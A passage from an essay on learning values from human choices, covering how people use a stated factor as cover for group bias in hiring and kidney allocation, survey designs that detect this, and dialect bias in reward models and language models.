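Averages could also hide a division of opinion. If a third of the participants held each view, approval would fall moderately after most of the disclosures, as if everyone were mildly concerned. Since each participant would answer about both pairs of patients, the researchers could count how many people hold each view.

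## Whether the factor is a real reason or a cover for the attribute

All of these experiments assume that when people endorse health as a factor, health is their real reason. But someone might cite health only because it favors the patient they already prefer, or might give it extra weight because illness makes them think of group 1. In either case, part of the weight on health is really a weight on group, and a learner can learn it without data on which group each patient belongs to.

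### Reasons that follow the preferred candidate

Psychologists have studied such excuses mostly in hiring. In *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004) reported six studies of job and college admissions decisions in which people inflated the value of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had. They found this for both gender and race. Bias Interrupters' *Identifying Bias in Hiring Guide* (2022) describes the typical pattern. People tended to choose a man over the women he competed with whether he had more experience but less education or the reverse, and they cited whichever he had more of as the reason.

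Swapping the qualifications exposes the bias, because someone who really valued experience more would choose the more experienced candidate both times. A value learner given only the first set of choices would infer that experience matters most. Given both sets but not the candidates' gender, it would infer that people hardly care whether a candidate has more experience or more education, since they choose each kind of candidate half the time. In both cases, it would miss the gender preference that decided the choices.

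A similar experiment concerned jury selection. US lawyers may remove some prospective jurors without giving a reason, though not because of race. *Negotiating Peremptory Challenges* describes how Sommers and Norton asked people to choose between two prospective jurors, one familiar with police misconduct and the other skeptical of statistics. The choices depended on which juror was Black, which is the evidence of bias. Almost all participants (96%) gave one of those two characteristics as their most important reason, but that figure alone doesn't show that anyone was hiding anything, since an unbiased person would give the same reasons.

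People may not know that they are using a factor as a cover. Norton, Sommers and colleagues (2006), in *Mixed Motives and Racial Bias*, found that participants' level of prejudice predicted both which candidate they chose and how they justified the choice. In a second study, the justifications also arose naturally while participants were evaluating the candidates, so they were not just excuses made up afterwards. Asking respondents whether health is their real reason would therefore not settle the matter, because many would sincerely say yes.

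In Uhlmann and Cohen's *Constructed Criteria* (2005), participants considered a man or a woman for a stereotypically male job, such as police chief. They rated the man and an identically described woman as having the same traits, but changed their view of which traits the job required, in the man's favor. The participants who did this also tended to consider themselves more objective. The discrimination disappeared when people had to commit to their criteria before learning the applicant's gender.

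### A replication with the opposite result

This evidence is weaker than it once seemed. The original experiments used small samples. In 2020, Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann, reported a larger replication in *Creative destruction in science*. They also asked 194 scientists to forecast the results. The table gives the preference for the male candidate in standard deviations, so a negative number means evaluators preferred the woman.

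| Evaluators | Average forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.357 | −0.128 |
| Women | 0.110 | 0.018 |

Male evaluators slightly favored women, although 184 of the forecasters had expected them to discriminate against women. The candidate's gender had no overall effect on the criteria. Participants who thought they were highly objective did adjust the criteria, but in the woman's favor. One result gave the original theory some support. Men who had just received a blow to their self-image favored women less, though they still didn't prefer men.

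Attitudes may have changed over the 15 years. Tierney and colleagues also found that people who had taken part in similar studies, or who strongly rejected sexist beliefs, were more likely to favor the female candidate. They suspect that some men overcorrected for fear of appearing sexist. A value learner trained on such answers would treat the overcorrection as part of people's values. The designer should therefore test for hidden bias both for and against the disadvantaged group.

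The replication did not retest the effect of committing to criteria in advance, but Tierney and colleagues report a related experiment by Ebersole, in which people read about studies comparing day care with care at home. Participants rejected the method of whichever study contradicted their beliefs, unless they had first committed to a standard of evidence by saying which method they considered more valid. This supports early commitment as a way to stop people from bending their standards, but it is only indirect evidence about hiring or kidneys.

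Early commitment takes little effort, so it is worth using anyway. Freedman and colleagues did something similar when they asked one group of people which attributes should count before showing patients to another group. A designer could go further and ask each respondent, before they see any patients, how many extra years of waiting should make up for a major illness. If someone says six years but then chooses as if it were four when the ill patient is in group 0 and eight when the ill patient is in group 1, the designer can use the original six.

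Respondents who compare many pairs may also try to balance their choices across groups. *Colorblindness and Diversity* (Norton, Vandello and colleagues, 2007) reports that white participants who made several selections between candidates of different races often tried to appear colorblind by choosing a diverse set, regardless of the candidates' qualifications. Suppose a respondent normally picks the healthier patient 90% of the time, but in 40% of pairs picks whichever group has received fewer kidneys so far. If health is unrelated to group in those pairs, the respondent picks the healthier patient only 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74% of the time, and the learner would underestimate how much the respondent values health. Giving each person only a few pairs that mention race would reduce the pressure to balance their choices.

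### Distinguishing a cover from an open penalty

Using health as an excuse can produce the same choices as an open penalty on group 1, such as the 0.2 penalty in the kidney example. A respondent might never penalize group 1 openly but give health a weight of 0.5 when the healthy patient is in group 0 and the ill one is in group 1, and 0.1 when the groups are reversed. When both patients are in the same group, the respondent cannot favor one group over the other and gives health a weight of 0.3. The table shows who has the advantage.

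| Pair of patients | Open penalty | Health as a cover |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy in group 0, ill in group 1 | Healthy patient by 0.5 | Healthy patient by 0.5 |
| Ill in group 0, healthy in group 1 | Healthy patient by 0.1 | Healthy patient by 0.1 |
| Healthy and ill, same group | Healthy patient by 0.3 | Healthy patient by 0.3 |
| Both healthy, different groups | Group 0 by 0.2 | Tie |

Only the last row distinguishes the two respondents. When the patients are equally healthy, the respondent who uses health as a cover has no excuse for preferring group 0, so an auditor who compared only otherwise identical patients would miss the bias. The auditor also needs pairs in which the patients differ in health, with the groups reversed in half of them.

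The cover distorts what a blind learner finds. If we draw a healthy and an ill patient at random from the population, the healthy one is in group 0 and the ill one in group 1 half the time. The reverse happens in one twelfth of cases, and both are in the same group in the other five twelfths. The healthy patient's average advantage is then 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1/12 + 0.3 × 5/12 = 0.383, the same inflated weight as before. A survey that shows each combination equally often gives 0.3, as do pairs from the same group. Those pairs are especially useful because, if health were only an excuse, the respondent would be indifferent between a healthy and an ill patient of the same group.

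### Respondents who guess the attribute

These checks work because respondents know each patient's group. Many surveys hide the group, as Freedman and colleagues did with race, but respondents may still guess it from the other information they see.

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) discuss this kind of inference in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*. When a survey changes one detail of a description, respondents may also change their beliefs about details it leaves out. For example, people who read that a country is a democracy may also picture it as richer or friendlier to their own country. If they are then less willing to attack it, researchers can't tell whether democracy itself was the reason. Likewise, "other major illness" may suggest a patient's race, income or habits.

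Suppose respondents see only whether a patient is healthy, and let q(x) be the probability they give to the patient being in group 1. If they penalize group 1 by 0.2 when they are certain, and in proportion when they are not, their scores are

s(x) = 0.3 + 0.3x − 0.2q(x).

If the respondents know the true rates, q is 1/3 for a healthy patient and 3/4 for an ill one. The scores are then 0.533 and 0.150, the same as the blind learner's. The respondents have inferred group from health, as the blind learner did from the data.

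Averaging over the groups can't correct this, even if an engineer later matches each profile to a real patient and adds that patient's group to the data. The respondents never saw the group, so they gave a healthy patient 0.533 and an ill one 0.150 in both groups. The model would give group a weight of 0 and health a weight of 0.383. Averaging would leave health's weight unchanged, because health's apparent effect within each group already includes the penalty.

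Respondents' guesses about group membership can also be wrong, which may make the distortion larger than the real data would produce. If they think 90% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones belong to group 1, health gets a weight of 0.3 + 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.44. An ill patient would then have to wait 8.8 years longer than a healthy one to rank equally, instead of six. The designer can't predict the size of this distortion from patient records, because it depends on a stereotype.

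### Stating the attribute and withholding it

The way to detect such guesses is to run two versions of the survey. One group of respondents, chosen at random, sees patients' health and waiting times but not their group. The other also learns that both patients belong to group 0, or that both belong to group 1, so health can no longer tell them anything about group. The difference between the weights on health is

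weight with group withheld − weight with group stated = penalty × [q(0) − q(1)].

In the example, this is the same 0.083 that the blind learner adds to the weight on health. The table gives the weights for three kinds of respondent, who all know the true illness rates.

| Respondent | Group withheld | Group stated |
|---|---|---|
| Values health and ignores group | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Values health and penalizes group 1 | 0.383 | 0.300 |
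| Penalizes group 1 and ignores health | 0.083 | 0 |

For the last respondent, health is only a sign of group membership, so its weight disappears once the group is known. The middle respondent has both a real reason and a hidden one, and the test measures both. A learner should use the weight that health gets in the version that states the group.

*Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments* (Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, 2018) explains how to test whether one detail affects people through what it suggests about another. Researchers measure the first detail's effect with the second left unspecified, then again with it specified. The paper calls the reduction from the first measurement to the second the eliminated effect, and warns that it can reflect an interaction between the details as well as the inference. In the earlier case, people add 0.4 for good health in group 0 but only 0.2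 in group 1. If they treat ill patients in both groups alike, the average weight on health is 0.3 when the survey states the group and shows each equally often, but 0.333 when people have to guess the group, because they guess that most healthy patients are in group 0. The designer can detect the interaction by checking whether the weight on health differs between the two groups.

It also helps to ask some respondents, after they have made their choices, to guess each patient's group. If their guesses don't vary with health, a difference between the two versions must have some other cause. If the guesses do vary but the weights are the same in both versions, people noticed the connection and didn't act on it.

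The number of respondents needed depends on how consistently people choose. In the earlier pair in which the ill patient has waited seven years longer, the healthy patient leads by 0.033 if the group is withheld and trails by 0.05 if it is stated. If people choose a patient with a lead of 0.1 about 73% of the time, they will choose the healthy patient 58% of the time in the first version and 38% in the second. About 90 people per version would give an 80% chance of detecting this difference. If people choose a patient with a lead of 0.1 only 58% of the time, the test needs about 800 per version. A pair with equal waiting times would be much less informative, since most people would choose the healthy patient at either weight.

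Mentioning race might also make people more careful about everything, including health. A third version of the survey can check for this by leaving out the patient's group and removing the connection between group and illness. For example, it could say that the illness arises at random and is equally common in both groups. Dafoe and colleagues similarly suggest describing a detail as the result of chance. Respondents who believe the description have no reason to guess that an ill patient is in group 1. In the example, they would score healthy patients at 0.5 and ill ones at 0.2, again giving health a weight of 0.30. If this version agrees with the one that states the group, heightened caution is unlikely to explain the result.

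### When the attribute changes what the factor means

Knowing a patient's group can also give respondents a good reason to interpret health differently. *Bias Is Not Color Blind* (2025) considers selection tests that favor people of a certain race or gender. If employers ignore race and gender, they will overrate the people the test favors, so they must take the bias into account to choose the best candidates.

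A health record can be biased too. Suppose a clean record always means good health in group 0, but a quarter of group 1's patients with clean records have an undiagnosed illness. A respondent who cares only about actual health would add 0.30 for a clean record in group 0 and 0.225 in group 1. This would look like prejudice against healthy members of group 1, although the respondent is only allowing for missed diagnoses. The survey can prevent this confusion by stating that the same doctors have examined both patients thoroughly.

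The allocation program can't avoid the problem by changing the wording, because its records are less accurate for group 1. It could use each patient's group to interpret the record, but people said group should not count. Better screening before patients join the list would solve the problem without using anyone's group. If that isn't possible, the designer has to ask people whether rejecting race as a reason also means rejecting it as evidence about health.

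Even when a survey states the group, respondents may infer from a patient's illness that the patient smoked or had little money for doctors, and penalize the patient for that. The designer could state those facts too, but no survey can list everything that an illness might bring to mind. Some inferences are also legitimate. If people value health because it predicts a longer life, stating life expectancy will reduce the weight on health, perhaps to zero, but that would not make health a cover. The test shows how much of a factor's weight depends on a particular inference. Whether that part belongs in the model depends on people's own judgments about what should count.

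### Reward models and dialect

Chatbot developers face the same problem on a much larger scale, because they train chatbots to produce answers that score well with a reward model. The raters whose choices train the reward model are supposed to favor quality, such as accuracy and helpfulness. But an answer's wording can also suggest a social group, because people associate some dialects with race.

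Language models had this problem even before reward models were involved. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models passages in African American English and standard American English and asked about the speakers. Some of the passages had the same meaning in both dialects. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them of crimes and sentence them to death. When asked directly about Black people, the models were much more positive. Training on human feedback had improved these direct statements but not the associations with dialect. The dialect prompts never mentioned race, so a test that only checked responses to the word "Black" would have missed the problem.

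*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on texts in African American English and matching texts in White Mainstream English, the paper's term for the English that white Americans typically use. Some of the African American English texts were machine-translated and others were written by people. The reward models agreed with human preferences about 4% less often, on average, when the texts were in African American English. They often scored these texts lower than the mainstream versions, and they favored replies in mainstream English even when the user had written in African American English.

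The matching texts have the same content, so content can't explain the lower scores. A clumsy machine translation could still make a text worse, which is why the texts by human writers are important. The preference for mainstream replies is harder to judge, because some users might find it patronizing if a chatbot imitated their dialect. A designer would have to ask them before treating that preference as a bias. The lower accuracy is more clearly a problem, since nobody would want a chatbot to learn less reliably from conversations in one dialect.

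A reward model could give a dialect a lower score for several reasons. The raters may have disliked the dialect, or the underlying language model may have picked up a negative association with it in earlier training. It is also possible that the raters were fair but the reward model learned to treat the dialect as a sign of low quality. This last case is the reverse of the kidney problem, because a disavowed attribute stands in for an endorsed factor.

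For example, suppose that 80% of the mainstream English answers in some training data are correct, but only 40% of those in African American English, because the developers used an older, weaker model to produce them. The raters give each answer 0.3 and add another 0.3 if it is correct, whatever its dialect. The reward model can check half of the answers and scores those as the raters would. For the rest, its best guess is the average for the dialect, which is 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.54 for mainstream English and 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.42 for African American English. It therefore penalizes African American English by 0.12 on the answers it can't check, even though the raters were unbiased. If the raters had also subtracted 0.2 for the dialect, the penalty would be 0.2 on answers the model can check and 0.32 on the others.

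Developers can find out whether raters contribute to the penalty by having different raters score the same answer in each dialect. Equal scores would suggest that the problem lies in the training data or the underlying model. Mire and colleagues made the same comparison with reward models, so using the same texts for raters and reward models would show how much of the bias the raters could account for.

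### Training on matched pairs

One way to remove the penalty is to rewrite every training answer in the other dialect and add the rewritten copy to the data with the same score as the original. Dialect then doesn't predict whether an answer is correct. In the example with fair raters, if the data contained equal numbers of original answers in the two dialects, 60% of the answers in each dialect would be correct, and the reward model would give 0.48 to any answer it couldn't check.

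Copying the scores works less well if the raters were biased. An answer first written in African American English keeps its deduction of 0.2, and its mainstream copy gets the same deduction. The average scores no longer differ by dialect, but the model can learn to penalize whatever else those answers have in common, such as their topics. The same problem arose with home addresses in the kidney example, where the penalty moved to another feature. Rating both versions again would not help, because the raters would subtract 0.2 again. The developers should instead estimate the raters' penalty from the matched pairs and remove it from the scores before training.

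Another option is to require equal average rewards for the two dialects. With fair raters and the original data, that would mean adding 0.12 to every answer in African American English, so a wrong answer in that dialect would outscore an equally wrong one in mainstream English. There is at least a moral argument for parity when patients are competing for kidneys, but an answer has no claim to a higher score. Users should get equally good answers whichever dialect they write in, and matched pairs serve that aim better as long as the rewritten versions keep the meaning.

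### Testing a language model's reasons

A developer can adapt the hiring experiments to test a language model that screens job applicants. The model would choose between a man with more experience and a woman with more education, then choose again with their qualifications swapped. If it chooses the man both times and gives a different reason each time, its explanations don't describe what drove the choices. The test is easier to run on a model than on people because the developer can start a new conversation for each comparison, so the model can't try to balance its earlier choices. But a model, like an experienced survey participant, may respond differently when a test is obviously about bias.

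Kidney allocation shows why agreement with people's choices is not enough. Dickerson and colleagues gave several models the 14 comparisons that McElfresh and colleagues had used with people, in which patients differed in age, drinking or number of dependents. Each model answered the set 60 times. The models mostly agreed with the human majority on age and drinking but not on dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku favored patients with fewer dependents, the opposite of what most people chose. Others, including GPT-4o, favored the patient with more dependents when nothing else differed, but did not match people's choices when age and drinking differed too.

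The researchers suggest that people think about a patient's family while some models give it less weight. That may be right, but having dependents could also lead both people and models to guess at a patient's age, sex or background. The survey stated age, so respondents didn't need to guess it. To find out whether guesses about sex or background matter, researchers would have to state those attributes in one version of the survey and withhold them in another.

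The models also gave much more uniform answers than people did. About 17% of the human answers went against the majority, compared with between 0.2% and 6% for the models. A model that always chooses the healthy patient over an ill one will do so whether its weight on health is 0.300 or 0.383, so repeating the question doesn't show which weight it uses. The tester should instead vary the ill patient's extra waiting time until the model's choice changes. With the weights in the example, this would happen at 6 years if the group is stated and at about 7.7 if it is withheld. If the model is consistent, six questions that each halve a ten-year range would locate the switch to within a few months.

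Dickerson and colleagues found that further training on a small number of human decisions often brought the models' choices closer to people's and made the models more willing to express indecision. But if people gave health extra weight because they guessed that ill patients belonged to group 1, such training copies that extra weight too. The developer therefore has to correct the human weights before using them as the target.
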